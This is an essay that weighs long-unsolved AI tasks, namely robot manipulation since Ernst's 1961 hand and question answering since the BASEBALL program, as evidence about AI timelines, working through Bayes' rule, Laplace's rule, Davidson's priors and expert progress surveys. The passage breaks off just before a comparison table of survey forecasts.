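# Long-unsolved AI problems as evidence about timelines: robot manipulation and open-ended question answering

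## The argument and the two tasks

According to the argument from slow progress, current methods in artificial intelligence (AI) will not lead to human-level AI, or will not do so soon, because researchers were still working decades later on tasks taken up in the field's first years. Human-level AI means AI that can do what people can do; some definitions include physical work and others only mental work. Two tasks used as examples are robot manipulation (handling objects with a robot arm or hand) and question answering (using a computer to answer questions put in ordinary language).

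Researchers had early working systems for both robot manipulation and open-ended question answering by the end of 1961. As of late 2026, computers can answer questions on almost any subject, often very well. Robots are improving fast but still handle objects unreliably outside narrow settings.

Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Researchers set the task decades ago.
2. Able people have worked on it ever since.
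3. Nobody has solved it.
4. Human-level AI must be able to do the task, or must have whatever ability the task is still waiting for.

The last step assumes that human-level AI needs question answering, so solving question answering removes one obstacle. This is easy to confuse with the stronger idea that question answering needs human-level AI. Computer scientists informally call a problem "AI-complete" when they believe that solving it would take full human-level AI, and the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* gives understanding natural language as a likely case. If question answering were AI-complete, solving it would mean that human-level AI had arrived, and the failure to solve it by 1990, say, would show only that human-level AI did not exist in 1990, which was already clear.

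People conclude from the four steps that current methods cannot reach human-level AI and that human-level AI is a long way off. They often hold both conclusions, but a person can accept either one and reject the other.

Even if current methods cannot produce human-level AI, we cannot infer when it will arrive, because someone might find the missing idea next year. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, went from a research paper in 2018 to a mass-market product in 2022. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, flatly denied in a May 2025 interview that making language models bigger would lead to human-level AI (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces part of the interview). Yet in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people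 in every domain.

Even if human-level AI is a long way off, the right method might already exist and take decades to carry out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the example of gravitational waves in a 2018 essay, which the forecasting group AI Impacts quotes at length in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019). Einstein predicted the waves in 1916. In 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use, Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually worked, but the first detection came 48 years later, in 2015. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder still and will take hundreds of years.

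Each conclusion also needs a premise that the four steps leave out. Blaming current methods requires showing that they have had a fair try. They had not had one for most of the period, because LeCun and Manyika date the effort to revive neural networks, under the new name "deep learning", to about fifteen years ago. Some fifty of the sixty-five years since 1961 therefore mostly show how other methods did. Predicting a long wait requires assuming that the coming years will resemble the past ones in money and computing power as well as in ideas.

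### What current methods are

AI Impacts uses "current methods" to mean techniques that engineers already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and concedes that it has not defined the term precisely. In practice, the phrase now means large neural networks trained on large datasets.

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training sets those numbers using examples, without anyone writing rules for the task. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next example.

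In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It gives each word in its vocabulary a probability. If the actual next word had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. LeCun points out that this suits text because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can spread its probability over every candidate, whereas nobody knows how to do the same over all the frames that might come next in a video. This difference matters for the two tasks because a robot, unlike a question-answering system, cannot work from text alone.

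Fine-tuning comes afterwards and trains the model on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as good answers written by specialists to a few thousand questions. Engineers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning is convenient for computer programs and mathematical proofs because a machine can check them.

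Robot makers have adopted the same method. A robot foundation model is a pretrained network that turns camera images, other sensor readings and instructions into movements. Much of its training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the session. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the engineer Benjie Holson on the usual procedure, in which people repeat an activity of ten to thirty seconds hundreds of times and a network learns to mimic the recordings. Brooks thinks this will fail because it leaves out the sense of touch.

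The argument depends on how broadly "current methods" is defined. LeCun wants to replace language models with "world models", which predict how a situation will change when someone acts on it. But his world models are still neural networks trained to make predictions. Someone could accept all of his criticism of language models and still expect known techniques, arranged differently, to be enough.

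### Handling objects

Manipulation covers grasping, moving, using and assembling objects. Dexterity is skill at varied manipulation tasks that need fine control of force and position. Brooks's 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* gives the example of reaching into a trouser pocket and pulling out the car keys without looking.

Robot manipulation research is usually said to start with a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ernst's *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (1961). Heinrich Ernst, a student of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, connected a motorised remote-handling arm to MIT's TX-0 computer. The hand had touch sensors but no camera because, in Ernst's words, "organs for vision are too difficult to build at the present time" (quoted in Nilsson, 2009, *"Hand-Eye" Research*). A program of nine statements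 made the hand feel around on a table for a box, store the box's position, search for blocks and put them into the box. If someone moved the box, the hand carried on until it bumped into it, then updated the stored position and continued. Nilsson notes that the program contained no special instruction for this. Ernst's hand also stacked blocks, according to Brooks, and a film of it survives.

Other narrow successes followed quickly. In December 1970 an MIT system used a camera and a robot arm to examine a small structure of blocks, take it apart and rebuild it. In the early 1970s a team at Stanford had an arm assemble the water pump of a Model T Ford, partly by touch, including driving in the screws. According to Nilsson, these feats were possible because the MIT system had precise lighting and carefully made blocks, and the Stanford arm had tools in fixed places and screws supplied by a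 feeder.

The long-unsolved part of robot manipulation is handling variety. Computer-controlled arms have worked for about sixty years in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Manipulation becomes difficult when the objects are unfamiliar, soft or jumbled together. In the warehouses that Brooks described in 2018, robots carried whole shelves of goods to a packing station, where a person had to pick out the right item and put it in a box. Brooks saw very little progress in handling cloth or meat, or in helping a person into bed. The standard robot hand of 2017 was still a pair of parallel fingers that slid together and apart, the same basic mechanism that Brooks had programmed at Stanford forty years before.

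"Solved" has no agreed threshold, so the number of years without success depends on which threshold is chosen. Robots could manipulate objects by the early 1970s if the water pump counts as success, but still could not in 2018 if success requires the car keys.

### Answering questions

"Open" has two senses in question answering. In open-domain question answering, the question can be about any subject, and nobody supplies a passage that contains the answer. An open-ended question has no single correct answer, so someone has to compose a reply, which can be good or bad in many ways. "What is the capital of Mongolia?" could appear in an open-domain test, but it isn't open-ended because it has one short answer. "Did the Red Sox play well in July?" is open-ended even though it is only about baseball.

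*Baseball* (Green, Wolf and colleagues, 1961) described an early landmark program that was closed in both senses. The program answered English questions about one season of the American League, using stored data on the month, day, place, teams and score of each game. Users entered questions on punched cards, and the program looked up each word in a dictionary, marked off the phrases, and reduced the question to a list of attributes and values. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then searched the data for matching games and printed the missing value.

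Harder questions took more than one search. To find how many days in July had eight teams playing, the program listed the teams that played each day, counted the teams on each list, kept the days with eight, and counted those days.

Questions were severely restricted. Each could have only one clause and could not contain "and", "or" or "not", nor words such as "most" or "highest". The program could not determine whether a team had ever won six games in a row. Its output was an outline of the matching data, because nobody had yet tried to make it produce English sentences. Even so, Green and colleagues thought it could answer millions of meaningful questions, and they expected no important difficulty in lifting several of the restrictions. They also thought most of the program would work unchanged on another subject, such as voting records.

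BASEBALL's developers were more cautious about ambiguity, which they called largely unsolved. They could think of five meaningful readings of the question whether the Red Sox won most of their games in July, and choosing among them took knowledge from well outside the question. This problem gets worse with every new subject a system has to cover. Building a program that could answer questions on any subject was therefore much harder than the list of missing grammar suggested, and systems that can do it arrived only with the language models of recent years.

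### Who has made the argument

AI Impacts has a list of published arguments that current methods will not lead to human-level AI. Under the heading "Lack of progress", it refers to tasks that people specified several decades ago and have not solved, giving as examples "effectively manipulating a robot arm, open-ended question-answering". AI Impacts does not say which sense of "open" it intends. It classes the argument as an "outside view", meaning an argument based on similar past cases and not on how the methods work.

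For support they cite the manipulation section of Brooks's 2018 essay and, without naming a section, an essay of the same year by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan. They took no stance on how strong the arguments were, and they included works that plausibly support pessimism whether or not the writer had reached that conclusion. That caveat matters for Brooks, who listed seven hard things to show where research effort should go, not to prove that a method had failed. By September 2025 Brooks was also writing that language models answer general questions with a proficiency nobody had expected so soon, though with a strong tendency to make things up. Current methods had largely solved the question-answering half of the 2019 example.

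AI Impacts defines human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many workers use their hands, so human-level AI in this sense requires solving robot manipulation. People who define human-level AI as a matter of thinking need a further claim, that robots' clumsiness reveals some missing mental ability.

LeCun made that claim in a talk in Paris in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He pointed to the absence of domestic robots, and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, as proof that language models do not understand the physical world and will not lead to real intelligence. This argument is stronger than one based only on how long the problems have gone unsolved, because LeCun also gives a reason for the failure, which is that predicting video is much harder than predicting text.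 It supports the conclusion about methods but is not evidence about dates.

A milder version appears in online discussions of AI risk. People argue that skilled robots running on learned models would suggest that human-level AI was close, so the lack of them suggests that it is not. Some add that robots have to be reliable because their mistakes break things, so unreliable robots may mean that researchers have yet to learn something fundamental. One reply is that the evidence does point this way but deserves little weight, because the danger lies in reasoning and planning, which do not require physical dexterity.

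In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay posted to a forum on 22 November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) discusses missing abilities rather than tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI. The essay lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Neither manipulation nor question answering is among them. Bouchard illustrates data efficiency with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games, about eighteen and a half years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top rank.

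Bouchard asserts that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems and that making them larger will not lead to AGI. The essay is less consistent about timing. Bouchard rejects the argument that slow progress means AGI is centuries away, because extending a trend without knowing its cause is not a sound way to predict. Bouchard also says that nobody can tell whether AGI is 30 years away or 120. Yet the essay relies on slow progress for a shorter-term prediction, that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, based on what Bouchard calls a "vague intuition" drawn from the state of research on the same six problems.

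The best objection came from a commenter under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, who thought "no progress" was too strong a claim. OpenAI's model o3 had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a pattern from a couple of examples. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle before choosing an answer. The commenter acknowledged that this was inefficient but doubted that the older GPT-3 could have reached the same level with a trillion attempts. Bouchard replied that AI systems had long had a tiny amount of generalization and still had only a tiny amount. The commenter's argument is stronger. Researchers can make most of the progress needed to solve a problem while it remains unsolved, so calling it "unsolved" doesn't show how much work is left.

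## What years without success can show

Years of failure count against a method only if the method should have succeeded by now. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

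Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that current methods are enough for a task such as robot manipulation. Suppose also that, if they are enough, the wait for success is exponential with a mean of 20 years, meaning that the chance of success in any year, if it hasn't come already, is always about 5%. The chance of no success after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/20). If the methods are not enough, the chance of no success is 1, so the likelihood ratio is also e^(−*t*/20). After 65 years without success, this ratio is 0.039, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.039 and the probability falls from 50% to about 4%.

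This seemingly very strong case against current methods depends on two debatable numbers, the 65 years and the 20-year mean.

### When the clock starts

Nobody was using current methods in 1961. Counting from 2012, when deep neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, gives 14 years of failure and a likelihood ratio of 0.50, which lowers the probability only to 33%. For manipulation, even 2012 may be too early, because robot researchers had no large datasets of robot movements until about 2022. Counting from then gives four years of failure and a ratio of 0.82, which lowers the probability only slightly, to 45%.

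So the same task, starting belief and formula give anything from 4% to 45%, depending on the start date. The right date depends on the claim. Counting from 1961 is fair for someone who doubts that any method will ever give robots human dexterity, but not for someone who doubts large networks trained on large datasets, because for decades nobody had either.

Late start dates are also risky, because supporters of a failing method can always claim that the real attempt began last year. We can guard against this by stating in advance how much data and how many years a fair attempt would involve, and then keeping to those criteria.

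The 20-year mean matters about as much as the start date, and nobody has measured it. If the mean were 100 years, 65 years of failure would lower the probability only to 34%.

The economist Nicholas Wu (2026) analyses the general form of this difficulty mathematically in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. In Wu's model, a person works on a problem by thinking up approaches, without knowing whether the problem is easy or hard or whether each approach is valid or flawed. A valid approach succeeds at a random moment, sooner on average if the problem is easy, and a flawed one never succeeds. Failure so far could therefore be due to a flawed approach or a hard problem. One of Wu's examples is a computer scientist trying to build human-level AI without knowing which design to use or how large the system has to be.

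Adding this uncertainty to the example changes the result a good deal. Suppose we split the 50% for "current methods are enough" into 25% for an easy task, with a mean wait of 20 years, and 25% for a hard one, with a mean wait of 200. After 65 years of failure, "enough and easy" has dropped from 25% to about 1%, but "enough and hard" has risen slightly to 26%. The total is 28%, compared with 4% without the added uncertainty. The chance of success in the next ten years has fallen from 11% at the start to about 2%. In this example, a long failure is strong evidence that the methods won't work soon but only weak evidence that they never will.

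Wu also proves that the best strategy sometimes returns to abandoned approaches when the difficulty is unknown, but never does when it is known. Researchers returned to neural networks after the method had been out of favour for long periods, and it was the approach that worked for language.

### Forecasting the next ten years

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability and a mean wait, and people who have neither often use Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace devised it for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next try succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that all of the next *m* tries fail is

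(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one success is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If each year counts as one try, then after 65 years without success, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/76, or about 13%.

The rule assumes that the tries are independent and that every possible value of the unknown chance of success is equally likely beforehand (Zabell 1989). The second assumption implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, although it sounds like modest ignorance.

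Laplace's rule also makes the answer depend on what counts as one try. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One seismologist treats the decade as a single try and gets a one-third chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Another treats it as ten yearly tries and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by cutting time into ever smaller pieces. After a period *T* without success, the chance of success within a further period *t* is then *t*/(*T* + *t*), which is one half when the two periods are equally long.

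For a 65-year record, the correction makes almost no difference, and the estimate is still 13%. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that both versions are too optimistic when the record is short and there was always reason to expect a long wait. Both conditions hold for robot learning since 2022, so the 67% chance of success within ten years that Laplace's rule gives it is not credible.

The best-known attempt to fix the rule is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It is about AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person, so physical work is left out. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956, the usual founding date of AI research, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into it and that AGI had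 not arrived.

Laplace's rule gives this person a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because, in 1956, the same rule would have given an unreasonably high 91% chance of AGI within ten years. He keeps the rule but lowers the first-year chance of success from 50% to 1 in *N*. The chance of success within *m* years after *n* years of failure is then *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

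Davidson settles on 1 in 300 after looking at how long other ambitious technologies took and how often inventions transform society. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak. The table shows the results of each method for the three start dates.

| Start of the clock | Years without success | Chance that the methods are enough (Bayes, 20-year mean) | Success within ten years (Laplace) | Success within ten years (first-year chance of 1 in 300) |
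|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 65 | 4% | 13% | 2.7% |
| 2012 | 14 | 33% | 40% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 4 | 45% | 67% | 3.2% |

The last column barely changes because someone who always expected to wait centuries learns little from 65 years of failure. A single task such as manipulation should be easier than AGI, so its first-year chance should be higher. If that chance is 1 in 50, the chance of success in the next ten years is 8% counting failures from 1961 and 16% counting from 2022.

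Davidson draws the same lesson about the argument from slow progress. In this framework, the failures since 1956 can't by themselves justify a probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. An estimate that low has to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures can, however, lower the estimates of people who started out very optimistic. Davidson tested this by giving 20% of the starting weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The failures up to 2020 raise that weight to only 23% if the first-year chance of success was 1 in 300, but to 67% if it was 1 in 10.

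Very early start dates lower the probability for 2036 less if early years, when people did little that could count as attempting AI, are given less weight. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, and counting every year equally cuts the probability from 12% to 0.23%, assuming a first-year chance of 1 in 50. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimates are between 1% and 7%.

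### Counting effort

If we give ancient years less weight because people achieved less in them, we should also give recent years more, since far more people now work on AI than in 1961, with far more computing power. We can do this by using effort instead of time in Sevilla and Erdil's formula. If the next decade sees as much effort as all the years before it, the formula gives about a one-half chance of success in that decade, compared with 13% when we count years.

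The premise is realistic. In Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades, and a total growing at that rate doubles in six and a half years. The conclusion is much less secure, because the formula gives every doubling of total effort a one-half chance of success, including the past doublings that failed. If effort has grown a thousandfold since the early days, it has doubled about ten times. Anyone who uses the formula then has to believe that the field was unlucky enough to fail all ten times, which had a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

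We could instead apply Laplace's rule to doublings of effort, counting each doubling as one try. Ten have failed, so the chance that the coming one succeeds is 1/12, or 8%. Both calculations use the same figures for research effort, but they make different assumptions about whether the millionth year of research is as likely to bring success as the tenth was.

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason for thinking about effort in doublings. When we don't know even roughly how hard a problem is, it could need a hundred units of effort or a hundred thousand. If all scales within some range are equally likely, then before work starts, each doubling of total effort within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem.

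Davidson's version counts every 1% increase in total research effort as a try. If effort grows steadily, the number of tries per year stays constant, as it does when each calendar year counts as a try. Counting effort therefore raises the forecast only when a field grows unusually fast. Davidson assumes that research effort normally grows 4.3% a year and that effort in AI grows 11%, which raises the central probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

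Counting the computing power of the largest training run gives 15%. This figure depends heavily on assumptions about spending. One of the calculations behind it gives 7% if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson combines all the methods into an overall estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The estimate drops to 4.6% given that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025.

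Davidson presents these probabilities as starting points. The framework deliberately leaves out expert surveys, which gave higher probabilities, and all evidence about what AI systems can do. A forecaster who ignored those capabilities in 2026 would be ignoring most of the relevant evidence.

### Tasks chosen because they are unsolved

All of these calculations assume that someone picked the task in advance and then waited to see what happened. People who argue from slow progress usually pick the task afterwards, by looking for old problems that are still open.

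Suppose early researchers had set fifty tasks, all solvable with current methods and each with a mean wait of 20 years for a solution. After 65 years, about two would still be unsolved through bad luck alone. Someone who examined only those two would wrongly conclude that each had just a 4% chance of being solvable with current methods.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that researchers took up manipulation and question answering because the problems seemed central to intelligence, and that nobody picked them later for being unsolved. Ernst's mechanical hand and the BASEBALL program both date from 1961. If the two tasks were chosen at the start, the long failure to solve them is real evidence.

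The reply works for the tasks themselves but not for how people have used them. In 2019, a task had to be unsolved to qualify as an example for AI Impacts. Someone compiling the same list today would drop question answering and keep manipulation, so the list would still contain only failures, as any list compiled this way must.

A fair test chooses the list of problems first, then counts how many were solved and how many were not. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* does this for famous open problems in mathematics, and finds that the share still unsolved halves about every 117 years. But its compilers could include only conjectures that people remember, and people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it. That would make progress in mathematics look faster than it was, which is the opposite of the effect that a list of unsolved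 tasks has for AI.

### Progress below a threshold

Some problems may be solvable only with a certain amount of data or computing power. Cotton-Barratt's model takes the extreme case, in which a problem has a difficulty *D*, using fewer resources than *D* achieves nothing, and using *D* solves it completely. Failure then shows that *D* is larger than the amount used so far, but not whether the approach is sound.

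Davidson considers two biological guesses at where such a threshold might lie. The first is the computation a human brain does in two weeks, about the shortest run a developer would need for testing, which comes to about 10^21 operations. On this view AGI was impossible until a training run reached that size, so every earlier failure is uninformative. The second is thirty years of a brain's activity, or about 10^24 operations. GPT-3, the largest language model when Davidson was writing, took about 3 × 10^23 to train. Davidson doesn't literally believe these hypotheses, but anyone who does should start counting years without success from a very late date.

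Mathematics recently changed suddenly, and the years that problems had gone unsolved would have been a poor guide to when that would happen. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that many mathematicians see such results as a "phase transition".

If success depends on reaching a threshold, failure can raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Suppose a robot needs somewhere between one hour and a million hours of recorded practice, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that is enough. There are about 20 doublings, so the first has a 5% chance. After a thousand hours without success, about 10 doublings remain, so the next has a 10% chance.

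It may also be that no amount of practice is enough. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out what happens when we add that doubt. Suppose someone is searching a desk with eight drawers for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers, so each drawer has a 10% chance of holding it at first. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 33%. But only one drawer is left, so the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

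If adding data is like opening the drawers, failure makes it less likely that current methods will ever succeed but more likely that they will succeed at the next step. In the easy-or-hard example, by contrast, failure reduced the chance of early success most. The results differ because the desk has a last drawer, and it is an open question whether there is a similar limit to how much data robot learning needs. People learn to handle objects from a limited amount of practice, which suggests that such a limit exists for at least one kind of learner, though perhaps not for today's networks.

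The threshold objection has a weakness, which is that it can excuse any failure. An alchemist could have said that lead turns to gold only in a furnace larger than any yet built. A claim about a threshold is credible only if there is some sign of progress below it, as there was in mathematics. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had been working on mathematical problems with AI since 2018, and that the field was a niche for years before the jump in the summer of 2025. Specialists can often see progress that outsiders cannot, because they measure something finer than whether a problem has been solved.

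### One obstacle or several

Two unsolved tasks seem to make a stronger case than one. How much stronger depends on whether they are unsolved for the same reason.

With the 14-year clock, one failure lowers the probability that current methods are enough from 50% to 33%. If two tasks remain unsolved for separate reasons, the likelihood ratios multiply, and the probability that the methods are enough for both falls to 20%. If both remain unsolved because of the same missing ingredient, one failure implies the other, so the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 33%.

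The effect on forecasts is larger. Davidson uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of completing AGI, given how many independent parts were still missing in 2020 and assuming that work on each began in 1956. With one part missing, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20%. It falls to 4% with two missing, 0.8% with three, and 0.03% with five. The chance of finishing by 2120 falls much more slowly, from 61% with one part missing to 8% with five.

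This is the strongest version of the argument from slow progress, because even a short list of obstacles can make early success almost impossible. But it assumes that the obstacles are independent, which Davidson calls an aggressive assumption. If AGI had a thousand parts and researchers had finished 997 of them, that success would not raise the calculated probability of finishing the last three.

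Obstacles can be real and still overlap. Bouchard's list of six unsolved problems includes both data efficiency and generalization, but a system that generalized better would need fewer examples almost by definition. Treating the six problems as independent would count some of the same difficulty twice.

If one missing ingredient had been holding up both robot manipulation and question answering, solving question answering would have allowed manipulation to be solved too. That didn't happen, so manipulation must have at least one obstacle of its own. This weakens the argument that the two tasks together reveal a general failing in current methods. It also means that success with language doesn't guarantee success with manipulation.

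### Why partial progress is better evidence

A series of measurements can separate hypotheses that the bare fact "unsolved" leaves almost level.

On the four-year clock for robot learning, failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.82. Suppose the success rate with unfamiliar objects rose from 20% to 60% over those four years. Someone might judge that such a rise had a 50% chance of happening if current methods are enough and a 10% chance if they are not. The rise would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, which combined with the 0.82 raises the probability that current methods are enough from 50% to 80%. If the success rate had stayed at 20%, that probability would have fallen. The numbers are invented, but for any plausible choice, the measurements change the probability more than the bare fact of failure does.

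Davidson makes the same point about when to use the framework. If we can measure what fraction of the needed progress we have made, we should work out the rate and extrapolate, as engineers did for decades with the number of transistors on a chip. A calculation from years of failure is for cases where no such measure exists. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen went further in a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in its post *New Paper*. They tried to forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained, rather than forecasting AGI itself.

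Timelines also depend on how far there is to go. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from about the end of 2024, accepts that progress is astonishing but argues that AGI is still not near, because the distance is so great. Its main complaint is that testers choose self-contained tasks with clear right answers, which are also the easiest to train a system on, and leave out tasks that no system can yet attempt. In the essay's example, a robot wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming, and looks ready to win the remaining events until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent.

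Cotton-Barratt adds that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, so finishing the other parts may barely bring a solution closer. For example, robots' average score could rise entirely because they handle rigid boxes better, even if they handle cloth no better than before. Measurements are more informative when testers report each kind of object separately, include the kinds that robots still fail at, and use the same test every year.

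## Expert estimates and past predictions, checked against events

People who have spent decades on a task can estimate how much of it is done. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, collected such estimates in *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he kept adding to until 2017. When he met someone with about twenty years in one branch of AI, he asked how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He often also recorded whether progress had sped up.

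Hanson wanted people to judge their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. If people instead define the field in hindsight by what has worked since, its progress will look faster than it was. Picking old tasks because they are still unsolved makes progress look too slow. Hanson's rule guards against both errors by setting the task before anyone looks at the result.

About fifteen people answered, and most gave figures between 5% and 10%. Aaron Dollar, a specialist in robot hands, said in 2014 that grasping and manipulation had come less than 1% of the way, but that progress was noticeably accelerating. Jeff Legault said 5% for robotics as a whole in 2016, and that progress had accelerated only in the previous five years.

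Estimates for language were higher. Claire Cardie said in 2013 that natural language processing, the field that includes question answering, had come 20% of the way. Henry Kautz said 10% in 2016 and thought progress had sped up over the previous five years. Peter Norvig broadly agreed with Cardie, but thought deeper question answering still had far to go. In constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, as in timetabling), two experts thought computers had passed human level twenty years earlier.

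If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, it needs another 20/*f* − 20 years to cover the rest. Cardie's estimate of 20% leaves 80 years, which puts human-level language processing in 2093. Dollar's estimate of less than 1% leaves more than 1,980 years. Hanson concluded that at current rates AI as a whole probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

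The 80-year figure for language failed quickly. Nine years after Cardie's answer, ChatGPT could write a passable reply to a question on almost any subject. Natural language processing covers more than answering questions, but steady progress of 1% a year can't account for the gap between the systems of 2013 and the chatbots of 2022.

The weak point is the assumption of constant speed. If the speed of progress doubles every five years, a field that covered 1% of the distance in the last twenty years needs another 33 years, not 1,980. If it doubles every ten years, the field needs 62. I have no measured doubling time for either field, so these are only illustrations, but they show that Dollar's remark about acceleration matters far more to the forecast than his 1%. With the five-year doubling, Cardie's 80 years shrink to 11, which would have pointed to 2024.

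When AI Impacts first tabulated the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* in 2014, only one person on the list had reported acceleration. By the time Hanson stopped adding names, four of the nine people with a recorded view had reported it.

### Why the estimates run from 24 years to 372

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger set of answers, from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The survey went to everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. Some of them were asked which area they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time.

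AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the same constant-speed arithmetic to both sets of answers. The table gives the time left for the median person in each group.

| Who answered | Median years left, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts (about 15 people) | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field (38 people) | 86 |
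| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 |
| 2016 survey, those who judged machine learning as a whole | 32 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 |

The longer people had worked in a field, the further away they placed its goal. Acceleration alone could produce this pattern, even if everyone reported past progress accurately. For example, a field might cover 5% of the distance to its goal in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. Someone who had worked in it for all twenty years would have seen an average of one percentage point a year, and at that rate the remaining 80% would take 80 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago would have seen three points a year, which gives about 27 years.

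In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first half. Progress may have accelerated, but AI Impacts also considers it possible that newcomers overrate the progress they have witnessed. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the figure for the most experienced group is based on eight people.

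Differences between fields account for some of the remaining gap. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 survey, and few people from the machine-learning areas that were then advancing fastest. Oddly, people in the 2016 survey who judged machine learning as a whole implied it would take 32 years to reach human level, while those who judged a narrow area implied 44, even though human-level machine learning should include the narrow areas.

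All these figures also assume that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. That assumption fits neither definition of human-level AI. If the definition includes physical work, manipulation must reach human level too, and if it covers only mental work, Dollar's 1% may be irrelevant.

When the survey team repeated the exercise in 2023, the median answer implied 19 years, a large drop from 2016. The team asked people about the past rather than asking for predictions.

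### Forecasts for laundry, LEGO and questions

The same surveys contain dated forecasts for particular tasks, several of which closely match robot manipulation and open-ended question answering. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a task. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

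AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions, and 738 researchers replied (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). About a year later, the writer Scott Alexander compared both rounds with what had happened in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table combines the published 2016 medians with Alexander's figures for 2022 and his verdicts.

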